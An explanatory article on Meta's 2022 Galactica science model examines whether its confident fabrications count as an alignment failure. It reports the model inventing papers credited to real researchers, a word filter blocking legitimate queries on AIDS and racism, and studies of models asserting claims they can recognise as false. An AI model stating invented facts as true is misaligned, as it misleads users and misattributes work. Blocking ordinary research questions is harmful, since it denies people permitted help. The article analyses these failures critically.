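# Meta's Galactica and the question of whether confident fabrication is an alignment failure

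## Language models, hallucination and alignment in brief

Galactica is a large language model for science from Meta AI, the research arm of the company that owns Facebook. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Galactica* as a new interface to scientific knowledge. Meta opened a public demo in November 2022, and users soon found that it produced false science and references to papers that do not exist, in an authoritative style. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, within three days of the launch (VentureBeat, 2023).

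Whether this was an alignment failure depends partly on how such a model produces false sentences and partly on the meaning of a few terms that researchers use in more than one sense.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Galactica has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a different one.

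Taylor and colleagues give an example in which Galactica turns a molecule's formula into its systematic chemical name. It writes the name in pieces, starting with "methyl" and later joining "th" and "iazole" to form "thiazole". On a test set of 17,052 compounds, the largest Galactica model got 39.2% of the names right. Another 9.2% were invalid, so about half were valid but wrong. The smallest model got none right, yet two thirds of its names were valid. A model can evidently learn to write valid chemical names well before it can match them to the right compounds.

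Nothing in this loop checks a statement against the world. The blog AI Weirdness prompted a small version of Galactica with "The number of giraffes that have flown on a lunar mission is currently", and the model continued with 28, of which 15 had been on the Moon and 13 on Mars. A number is the likely continuation after that opening, and whether it is 28 or 0 depends only on the probability the model gives each. Once 28 is in the text, the tokens after it have to fit that number, so the breakdown adds up.

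The probabilities come from training. Developers run a large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output, 120 billion of them in the largest Galactica) to lower a penalty. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicted the text, not on whether the text is true. The model still tends to give high probability to true statements that the text repeats often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom err on facts such as Einstein's birthday.

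Kalai and colleagues also warn against blaming word-by-word prediction itself, since human speakers produce one word at a time too. The loop has no step that would stop a false sentence, but why a false sentence would be probable is a question about the statistics of training. Any check on the output has to come from an additional component or from further training. Taylor and colleagues listed a verification layer among their future work and called it critical for production use.

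### Base models and assistants

A model with only this kind of training is called a base model, and it continues text. Given a question, it could plausibly continue with an answer or with another question, as on an exam paper. To turn a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers train it further, in a stage called post-training, on example answers, on people's choices between rival answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or on rewards for correct results. The assistant still writes token by token, but with different probabilities.

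Galactica was a base model, although Taylor and colleagues included task prompts in its training text, such as questions with answers and documents with summaries, so that it could handle common tasks without further work. These prompts came to 358 million tokens in a corpus of 106 billion, about 0.3%. Chemical properties made up more than three quarters of this, and dialogue only 5 million tokens. The team distinguished this approach from instruction tuning, a form of post-training on instructions and suitable responses, which they called a likely useful next step. A year later, the first author, Ross Taylor, wrote that the team had released a "demo of a base model without checks", partly to learn what scientific questions people would ask, which would have helped with instruction tuning and RLHF (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2023).

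(The version that AI Weirdness used bears the name "galactica-base". There "base" is the label of a size, 1.3 billion parameters, and all five sizes are base models in the sense above.)

Most later research on hallucination concerns post-trained assistants. A finding about ChatGPT may not hold for Galactica, so applying it to Galactica requires a separate argument.

### The vocabulary of false statements

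The word "hallucination" has changed meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean a false statement about the world.

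The senses of "hallucination" can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who studies factual questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state, for every evaluation, what they take as the reference for truth and which source takes precedence when two disagree. For a model that people consult about science, the natural reference is the world and the published scientific record.

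Some accounts also build a cause into the term. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in the output. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish it from lying, which requires a speaker to know that the statement is false. Under either usage, calling Galactica's output hallucination already assumes part of the answer to whether it was an alignment failure. It is safer to leave the cause open and define a hallucination as a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. For example, a model hallucinates if it states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes "plausible yet nonfactual content" and adds that models often give no hint of having made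 it up.

A confident fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents specifics, such as a paper or a result, with no sign of doubt. For example, a small version of Galactica completed a sentence about lasers made entirely of cotton balls by giving their maximum output as 1.39 watts, 14% more than that of a laser made of aluminium balls.

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. When the blog AI Weirdness prompted Galactica for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which nobody has achieved, the model cited a book called *A History of the Laser* by one Malkin, which the blog reported does not exist. Fabricated citations can also include the names of real researchers. Vice reported that Galactica cited real authors for papers they never wrote. A wrong citation refers to a real work that does not support the claim. "Global warming transforms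 coral reef assemblages" is a real article in *Nature*, and a model that cited it for a claim about lasers would produce a wrong citation. A reader can usually catch a fabricated citation in a minute by searching a library catalogue, but may have to read the work to catch a wrong one.

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Similarly, about 70 of every 100 references that a model assigns a probability of 70% should be correct. Calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but of little use. It also doesn't determine tone, and a model may assign a title a probability of 30% and still state it as flatly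 as one at 99%.

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available assistant model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong, when it should have said "I don't know". They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates if it only answers a fixed list of questions, does simple sums and abstains from everything else. It is harder to build one that abstains at the right moments and is still useful.

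Truthfulness means saying what is true, whereas honesty means saying what one believes without claiming more certainty than one has. Ren and colleagues test honesty by asking a model a factual question several times in neutral terms, treating a consistent answer as the model's belief, and checking whether the model contradicts that answer when a prompt gives it a reason to. One of their propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that answers "above 5%" to the neutral question but "below 5%" under pressure is dishonest, while one that answers "below 5%" both times is honest but mistaken.

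Invented details fit this scheme badly. If the neutral answers vary, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief, and they do not count what it then writes as a lie. Three different birthdays in three attempts suggest that the model has no belief about the date. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for AI speech, defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, so a model that asserts a date without any belief about it already fails that definition. The second half of the definition of honesty, about certainty, supports the same conclusion. All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs in some useful sense, and *Truthful AI* leaves that open for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2020.

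### Three possible diagnoses

*Truthful AI* describes alignment research as work towards AI systems that are motivated to help people achieve their goals. It treats truthfulness as a separate problem with many links to alignment, so a false answer alone does not show that a system is misaligned. Galactica's fabrications may reflect misalignment, a capability shortfall, a misjudgement in deployment, or some combination of these.

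In a working definition, a system is misaligned when its aims or behaviour depart from what its developers or users want, although it could do better. The claim that it could do better needs evidence. Evidence that the model had information marking a reference as invented, and produced the reference anyway, would favour this diagnosis. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found similar evidence in two post-trained models, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They collected questions on which the models often gave a wrong answer and then a false claim to support it. When tested on those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. These figures are most informative alongside the share of true statements that the same model rejects, because a model that called everything false would score 100%.

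A capability shortfall means that the system lacks the knowledge or skill that the task needs. Evidence for one would be an error that goes away when ability improves and little else changes. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spells the word out and finds one. Trends with size are similar evidence. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Galactica's accuracy also rose with size on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions, from 19% in the smallest version to 26% in the largest. That is a small gain for a model almost a thousand times the size, and repeating a popular error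 is a different fault from inventing a paper.

These two diagnoses are hard to separate because responding to a request for a reference can involve two abilities, recalling the right work and detecting when no such work comes to hand. Abstaining requires only the second, so proof that Galactica couldn't recall the right work wouldn't settle whether it could detect that failure. The term "negligent falsehood" from *Truthful AI* falls on the boundary between the diagnoses. It means a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have understood this. Applying the term requires asking what information the system had and what the AI of its day could do with it.

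A deployment misjudgement is a failure by the people who release a system for a use, or with claims, that it cannot support. Whether Galactica's release was one depends on what Meta's team knew, what it promised and whom it invited to use the demo. The model card, which Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* reproduces, describes the model as often prone to hallucination and cautions against production use without safeguards. The demo printed a warning under every output that language models are "prone to hallucinate text", according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. These warnings show that Meta knew of the fault, which counts against it, but also that it told users.

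Much then depends on whether those users could catch the errors. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared Galactica to a driving assistant in a car. The comparison assumes that users can spot the model's errors, as a driver can see the road. The Conversation published the opposite view, that the model is no use for explaining if only an expert can check its explanations.

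## The Galactica demo and its withdrawal

### Launch and takedown

Meta opened the Galactica demo on Tuesday 15 November 2022, on a website where anyone could type in a request. Scientists began posting its mistakes within hours. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) published two test queries the same day in *Experiment with GALACTICA*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus passed on examples from other users in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, a post he wrote that evening. The accompanying paper has nine authors, and its first public version is dated 16 November, according to the news site ActuIA.

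Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that Meta took the demo down early on the morning of Thursday 17 November. Papers with Code, the group within Meta AI that had built the model, thanked people for trying it and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". It gave no reason, but told researchers that the models were still available. Janelle Shane, who writes AI Weirdness, missed the demo and later tested the small version, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was still hosting.

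Reports differ on how long the demo lasted because they count the days differently. CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022), in its headline, and Gizmodo both give two days, the time from Tuesday to Thursday. MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) apparently counts Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday as a day each. VentureBeat (2023) gives three days and in the next sentence dates the takedown to 17 November, so the two-day and three-day figures are compatible.

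### The promises and the warnings

Meta claimed in its launch text that Galactica could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems, write wiki articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. On the website, Meta also listed literature reviews, lecture notes and answers to questions, with examples of each, and called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). LeCun made the broadest claim, tweeting on launch day that anyone could type in a text and Galactica would generate "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

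The site also carried warnings. ZEE5's *Meta trained an AI on over 48 million science papers* reports one in bold type that told users never to follow a language model's advice without verification. This was in addition to the line about unreliable outputs that came with every result. However, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) note in *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article for Wikipedia's editor-written newspaper, The Signpost, that the developers put their caveats at the bottom of a long account of the model's merits. A warning that is the same under every output also doesn't help readers decide which outputs to check, and they save little time if they have to check all of them.

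The promises had some basis. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* that Galactica did well on mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice questions, and JPxG and colleagues were also impressed by its results on equations and chemistry. But these tasks have short, checkable answers. A literature review or wiki article contains dozens of separate claims, any of which can be false, so good results on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence that a model can write one accurately.

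### Answers to ordinary questions

The most useful evidence about the demo comes from people who asked it for what the website offered. Davis typed in "wiki article on experiment to determine gravitational constant". The gravitational constant fixes the strength of gravity, and physicists measure it from the pull between known masses. Galactica wrote instead about Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested two predictions of general relativity. It correctly named Leonard Schiff, who proposed the experiment, and Francis Everitt, who led it, but much of what it wrote about them was false. According to the article, Schiff was a graduate student at Princeton in 1960 and received his doctorate in 1962, but he actually received it from MIT in 1937. The article also stated that NASA cancelled an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, in 1966 because of budget cuts, but that mission flew in 1976. The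 article also included a warning not to confuse "GP-B" with Gravity Probe B, although as far as Davis could determine they are the same thing.

Davis's other query was for a wiki article on the transit of Venus, the planet's passage across the face of the Sun. The opening definition was correct. The article then put the last known transit in 1882, despite a heading and a picture caption about the transit of 2004. It also listed past transits, including 41 separate years between 1545 and 1639, before breaking off in the middle of a date. Transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs. Transits did occur in two of the years on the list, 1631 and 1639.

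In both articles, the general statements are more accurate than the specifics. This is a problem for readers, because someone who checks the definition of a transit, or recognises Schiff and Everitt, gains confidence in the article just before the invented details begin.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tested Galactica on his own field and found fabricated citations. He entered "Estimating realistic 3D human avatars in clothing from a single image or video", which reads like the title of a computer vision paper. Galactica produced a nonexistent paper and code repository and credited both to a real researcher, as Black showed in a tweet that Stuff reproduces. Black wrote that in all his tests the output was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative".

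Others had similar results with requests of the same kind:

- Marcus estimated that 85% of a Galactica article about himself was incorrect, The Decoder reported.
- JPxG and colleagues requested an article about The Signpost, which has only ever existed online, and learned that it began as a print publication. They didn't save the text.
- CNET's reporter got a set of lecture notes on bone biology that would have made him fail his degree, and an answer denying that one plus two is three. This part of the article survives in a copy on WCP Blog, which adds that many of the references seemed to be fabricated.

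Shane tested the smaller model with questions she might plausibly ask during research. It gave the maximum output of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which she estimated was roughly a billion times too high. It gave the number of Pluto flybys by the New Horizons spacecraft as 17, when there has been one. She thought her results were representative of what demo users had seen, but she couldn't rule out that the largest model would have done better.

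These examples don't give an error rate, because people post the answers that amuse or alarm them, and nobody seems to have tested the demo on a random set of questions in the two days it was up. Davis's page is the most careful record, because he lists what Galactica got right next to what it got wrong, but it covers only two queries. The examples do show that users did not have to trick the system to get confident fabrications. Experts got them by asking straightforward questions about subjects they knew, several of them on the first or second attempt.

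### Prompts built to provoke

The most famous outputs came from a different sort of request. David Chapman, whom Marcus credits as perhaps the first to point out the problem, got an article on the history of bears in space. According to JPxG and colleagues, the article described Soviet bears and included fake citations, some to real scientists in the field. Another user got papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. One claimed that the glass supplies dietary silicon, which is good for bones and connective tissue, and a review described studies in which pigs that ate crushed glass gained weight and died less often. The same approach produced articles on the benefits of antisemitism.

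Shane also tried an invented medicine, prompting her copy of the model with the start of a sentence about which uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings the FDA, the American drug regulator, had approved. The model continued with chronic venous insufficiency, leg ulcers and nerve pain, and added that extracts were reportedly effective against psoriasis. When she asked which vaccine had undergone insufficient clinical trials, a question worded as if there were one, the model gave Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine as the answer.

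Each of these prompts contains a false or offensive premise, and a base model continues from the premise it receives. The demo's format strengthened this effect. Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, recalled that Galactica wouldn't write a poem about a sad goldfish when asked for one, but did it well when the request was written as a heading. In training documents, a heading is almost always followed by text on its subject, so "The benefits of eating crushed glass" works as a request for an article on those benefits, whether or not they exist.

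Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, told Lambert that many people had been "malicious" in prompting for articles in this way, although he had enjoyed some of the results, including a theorem on finding a girlfriend. His complaint is fair for the examples on antisemitism and crushed glass, because the people who prompted for them knew what they were asking for. Those examples are weak evidence of what an honest user would have received.

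Shane still rejected the charge of misuse. She argued that people searching with Galactica have to tell it what they are looking for, and that if it finds the thing whether or not it exists, the tool is at fault. Her argument is strongest for research, where people often ask about things that may not exist. A chemist who wants to know whether anyone has made a certain compound can't tell in advance if the question has a false premise. A search engine can at least return nothing relevant. The bears and the toenail clippings were easy to recognise only because they were absurd versions of a common situation in science.

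### The content filter

Meta had tried to prevent offensive output with a filter that rejected certain queries. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned no results, Vice reported. Users got a message that their query hadn't passed the content filters, with a reminder to "keep in mind this is a scientific language model".

AIDS has an enormous medical literature, and racism is a standard topic in sociology and public health, so a filter on these words blocked legitimate research. Articles in praise of antisemitism still got through. Meta has not explained how the filter worked, but the pattern suggests a list of forbidden words, which can't distinguish a question about prejudice from an expression of it. Taylor later confirmed to Lambert that the demo screened for words and that blocking harmless queries had itself caused offence.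 He said a developer couldn't win, whether it blocked too much or too little.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* records both faults, the bad science and the blocked queries. It lists minority groups and Meta among those harmed, but not the scientists whose names appeared on papers they did not write.

The filter checked for sensitive subjects, not accuracy, so it would not catch a false date for a doctorate or a fictitious paper on clothing in computer graphics. CNET quoted the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who called for more filters against misuse and for researchers to probe their models for hazards before release. He added that Meta's AI division, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no safety team. Filters against misuse could have stopped some of the provoked articles but would not have helped Davis or Black.

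Vice also pointed out that three months earlier, a demo of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had made "offensive and untrue" statements in public. This makes it hard to argue that Meta couldn't have foreseen what people would try with Galactica.

### The dispute over danger

Black worried mainly about the scientific literature. He expected Galactica's text to slip into real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to detect it. Researchers would then be cited for papers they had never written, and other papers would copy those citations. He wrote of an era of "deep scientific fakes" and thought a warning about hallucination was not enough. In November 2022, this was a forecast with no case yet to support it.

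Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the publication of Galactica pseudoscience. She wrote that a language model has no access to truth, or to any information beyond the distribution of word forms in its training text. She and her colleague Chirag Shah, who studies search technology, had argued in a March 2022 paper that a search system needs to do more than match or generate an answer, because people searching for information also need to compare sources and make sense of them. On this view, Galactica would have been the wrong kind of tool even if it had been more accurate.

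The claim about word forms can be taken too far, because the distribution of words in scientific text carries a great deal of information about the world. Galactica named Schiff and Everitt correctly on that basis alone. A more modest version is harder to answer. The model could not look anything up, so nothing else could correct its statistics when they were poor. According to The Decoder, Marcus made the related complaint that a "decent AI system" could check such information online.

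Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, thought the main problem was how Meta had presented the model. He called Galactica a "random bullshit generator", but he also compared it to the game of typing half a sentence and letting autocomplete finish it, which is harmless unless someone presents it as a source of facts. CNET's account of his view stresses that the system has no motive and isn't trying to produce falsehoods. Marcus wrote that Galactica "prevaricates", which in a person would mean evading a known truth. The examples from the demo can't show which description is right, because they include only the model's outputs and no information about its internal state while it produced them.

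Shane thought Meta's claims were worse than the model's errors. In her view, Galactica had the same flaws that researchers had been warning about for years in other large language models, and Meta's offence was to advertise it as a model that worked. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *A galaxy of deep science fakes*, called the output "authoritative, but subtly wrong", a quality that made the errors hard to handle.

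LeCun defended the project throughout. He described Galactica as a demo, not a finished product or a substitute for thinking. In a tweet reported by ActuIA, he explained that his comparison with driver assistance meant Galactica would not write papers by itself but would make writing them much less of a mental effort. This is a sensible account of what a writing aid might do, but it is a retreat from his launch tweet, in which he said that the user types in a text and receives a paper. After the takedown he complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

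Davis raised the question of misuse with LeCun directly, pointing out that the demo's home page suggested typing in a title for a wiki article. LeCun asked whether screwdriver manufacturers should put spikes on the shaft to stop people hammering nails with it. Davis replied that they shouldn't advertise screwdrivers for hammering nails. The record supports Davis on this point, because his queries followed the form that the page recommended.

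LeCun's more substantial argument, reported in Ng's letter, was that the misuse people feared from large language models had not occurred. The Decoder offered some support for this, noting that critics had predicted a flood of fake news when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, but none seemed to have arrived, even though comparable models had since become freely available. It added that researchers would use general-purpose models for their writing anyway, and that these might be less accurate than Galactica.

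This is a reasonable answer to the fear of deliberate propaganda, but it doesn't address Black's concern, which did not depend on bad intentions. A tired author who accepts a suggested reference without checking it isn't misusing the tool in any ordinary sense, and if the reference is fictitious, the damage is the same. Two years of experience with general-purpose models also couldn't reveal much about a system whose makers recommended it for scientific papers.

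Some reactions were friendlier. Miles Cranmer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, was excited to see where the work would lead, and advised users to treat Galactica as an advanced search of sketchy secondary sources and never to keep its output verbatim. Omar Sanseviero began a thread, preserved in the AI Incident Database, by praising Meta for releasing the model openly. Ng supported the researchers and saw exciting uses for their work, but also a risk of large-scale fakery. There was no established method for weighing such a model's benefits against its harms, so people with different intuitions were bound to disagree. He would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo went online.

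Ng's position would have required little work from Meta. Black's tests needed only a specialist and a text box, and a dozen researchers from different fields could have run similar ones in an afternoon before the launch.

### What the developers said later

A year after the launch, Taylor gave his own account, which Willison (2023) quotes. He said the team had eight people, about a tenth the size of other groups then working on large language models. They were overstretched and "lost situational awareness" at the launch, and so released the model without checks. They had expected people to take the demo in good faith, "warts and all", because it carried four disclaimers about hallucination. They had also hoped to collect scientific questions, and Taylor complained that journalists had instead asked about matters outside the model's domain. He added that the team should have known better.

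In the later interview with Lambert, Taylor made the release sound more deliberate. He said language models were not a priority at Meta then, and his team wanted to be first with a system of this kind even though OpenAI had perhaps 200 people working on the problem. A demo would quickly bring in many prompts and help a small group catch up. The team knew the release might be premature and the public might not be ready for it, especially from Meta. "It was just a risk we decided to take", he said, and probably a bigger one than they should have taken.

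These accounts are partly compatible, since a team can decide to take a risk and then, in the rush before a launch, fail to see how large it has become. But they assign responsibility differently, because overwork is more of an excuse than a calculated gamble. Both come from the project's leader, speaking a year or more after the event, and he still regards the criticism as overblown. He doubted that a better model would have changed the outcome, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election. He also blamed the poor citations partly on the demo's temperature setting. But if Meta's reputation had been the main problem, critics would probably have focused on the company. Davis and Black wrote about errors in specific outputs, which would have been errors whichever company released the model.

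Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and had never been meant as a product. She said people had suddenly begun to expect a product, for example one they could use to write their papers. She conceded that Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations and had released the model without a guide to responsible use, which it had since learned to provide. She also claimed that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but the article gives no figures to support this.

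Taylor's recollections contradict Pineau's account of how Galactica was meant to be used. He told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind. It had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor in which many scientists write their papers, to supply an assistant that would insert citations on request. Pineau ruled out using Galactica to write papers, although LeCun had advertised that use on the day of the launch.

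Her description of the launch as "low-key" is hard to accept too. By her account Meta put the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a researcher tweeted about it. The documentation for specialists does fit that description. In Meta AI's *Galactica 120B* (2022), the model card, the team named researchers who study language models as the primary intended users. The public side of the release was quite different:

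| Pineau's description in 2023 | The launch in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Meta put the model on GitHub | Meta also built a website with a text box open to everyone |
| A researcher tweeted about it | The chief AI scientist promoted it, and the announcement drew more than 7,000 likes |
| It was not for writing papers | LeCun's tweet promised a paper with references |

Pineau was among the senior Meta researchers who shared the announcement. The launch was a lot of publicity for a research model with known faults, though it may have seemed modest to a company with billions of users. Most of the people it reached would never have opened a model card.

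The reason for the takedown is less clear than most retellings suggest. Pineau said that Meta wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it". LeCun blamed the users in a tweet, which Vice took, along with other employees' remarks, to imply that the company had given in to criticism. Taylor told Lambert that he wasn't sure he was able to talk about it, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". He did not say what they were, and they could involve internal politics, a legal concern or something else. There is no independent evidence for any of these. The outcry over false science preceded the withdrawal and very probably contributed to it, but Meta has never published an account of the decision.

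## How Galactica produced a citation

Meta's team prepared Galactica's training text so that a researcher could stop mid-sentence and ask the model which work to cite. The launch paper describes the process in enough detail to trace a reference from the training text to the model's output. An appendix also counts invented references, though only for a smaller version of the model.

### The training text

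According to *Galactica*, the corpus contained 106 billion tokens, 83.0% of them from scientific papers. Code made up 6.9%, reference material such as Wikipedia and textbooks 6.5%, and databases of molecules, proteins and similar entities 2.0%. Most of the rest came from heavily filtered web pages. The corpus was small for the time, when GPT-3 and Google's PaLM each had at least 300 billion tokens. The team preferred quality to volume, leaving out papers from low-impact journals, for example, and wanted to find out whether a language model could work well on deliberately selected text.

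The corpus included 48 million papers, but about 40 million of these were only abstracts, used where the full text was not open access. Abstracts seldom contain references, so most of what the model could learn about who cites what came from the remaining 8 million or so papers.

Training ran for 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes over the corpus. Earlier research had suggested that repeating text harms a model, but the team found that Galactica's predictions on text outside the training set kept improving for four passes. The largest model began to overfit (to fit its training text at the expense of other text) at the start of the fifth pass, and the team stopped there. A work mentioned once in the corpus therefore came up about four times in training, and a work mentioned a thousand times came up more than 4,000 times.

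### Titles between markers

In many published papers, a citation is a number that points to a list at the end. A model that continues text can learn little from such a number, because the same number refers to different works in different papers. The team therefore replaced each citation with the title of the work and the surname of its first author. It put one special token before the title and another after the surname to mark where the reference starts and ends. For example, a citation of the paper on long short-term memory became "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the two tokens.

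To get a reference, a user writes the text that leads up to it and adds the opening marker. The model then generates the reference token by token, as it would any other text, until it produces the closing marker. It uses only its parameters and up to 2,048 tokens of preceding text, and does not search a list of existing works.

In one example from the launch paper, Galactica predicted a citation correctly. The team gave it a passage from *Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2015), a study of methods for estimating integrals. The passage cites Bach's "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions", then says that two algorithms converge faster than random sampling, and breaks off where the next reference belongs. Galactica supplied "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms, Bach", which is the work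 *Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature* cites at that point.

The two titles have the same first four words and the same first author, so the model had to choose between them at the fifth word. Each later word had to fit the words before it, but nothing else tied the title to an actual paper. Suppose the model had started with "On the Equivalence between Herding and" and continued with "Random Feature Expansions, Bach". Every piece would have come from a real reference, and the author would have been a real researcher in the right field, but the title would have belonged to neither paper. The team knew of this risk. *Galactica* describes storage in a model's weights (its parameters) as less reliable than a database because a model may blend pieces of information together, which it calls hallucination.

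### Titles or identifiers

The team considered giving every work an alphanumeric identifier instead, and tested both formats on models with 6.7 billion parameters. The tests covered 1,705 methods and 4,735 datasets from machine learning. The model received a name, such as ResNet, followed by the opening marker, and had to cite the paper that introduced it, in this case "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He".

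The appendix to *Galactica* sorts the answers into correct, hallucinated and incorrect. It does not define the last two labels, but they apparently correspond to fabricated and wrong citations. It also groups the results by how often the corpus mentions the paper in question. These are some of the groups for methods:

| Mentions of the paper | Titles: correct | Titles: fabricated | Titles: wrong | Codes: correct | Codes: fabricated | Codes: wrong |
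|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| 25–49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

When a method's paper had a single mention, more than half of the title model's references were fabricated. The model did worse on datasets. For papers with one mention, 62.5% of its references were fabricated and only 1.4% were correct, and even for papers with 500 or more mentions, 6.1% were fabricated.

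Some wrong citations were therefore real papers, and fabrications made up a smaller share of errors for better-known work. They accounted for nearly two thirds of the title model's errors on methods with one mention, and less than a quarter on those with 100 to 499. Above 500 mentions, every error was a real paper cited in the wrong place.

The codes almost eliminated fabrication, but the answers got worse. A model can't work out a code from the context, so if it hasn't memorised the right one, it tends to produce some other paper's code. A title often names the paper's method or subject, which probably explains why titles helped most with obscure papers, where they raised accuracy from 1.8% to 13.8%, and made no difference with the most famous. But a model that can work out a likely title can also produce one for a paper that nobody wrote, as the demo did when Michael Black typed in a phrase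 from his own field.

The team's own results support its choice of titles over codes. Titles gave more correct references than codes in every group below 500 mentions, for both methods and datasets. Nearly all the errors with codes would also have been citations of real but incorrect papers, which are harder for readers to catch than fabricated ones.

The paper says that titles are more prone to hallucination "at lower scales", which implies that larger models invent fewer of them. This is plausible because larger versions of Galactica cited more accurately, but the tables cover only one model size and cannot confirm it. There is no such count for the 120-billion-parameter model or the demo, so the rate at which the public version fabricated references is unknown.

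### Accuracy in the citation tests

The paper's main text has three more tests, which cover all five model sizes but count only correct answers. The first has 644 machine-learning concepts, each paired with the paper that introduced it. Its prompts are sentences such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the opening marker. The second has 110 concepts from other fields, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics. The third uses 1,869 passages from papers that the team had kept out of training. The team cut each passage off just before a reference and checked whether the model could supply it.

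The team compared Galactica with two conventional search methods. The first was a keyword search over the titles and abstracts of all the references and over snippets of text that cite them. The second turned texts into lists of numbers and returned the works whose numbers were closest to those of the query. The team tested the second method both as its developers had released it and after training it on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers from the Galactica corpus.

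| System | 644 machine-learning concepts | 110 other concepts | 1,869 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Numerical search, as released | 16.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Numerical search, after training | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

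The largest model beat every form of search on every test. The team called this an important result and expected language models to become a valuable new tool for exploring the literature. The second test had only 110 concepts, so the figure of 69.1% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction, but the lead over keyword search is far larger than that.

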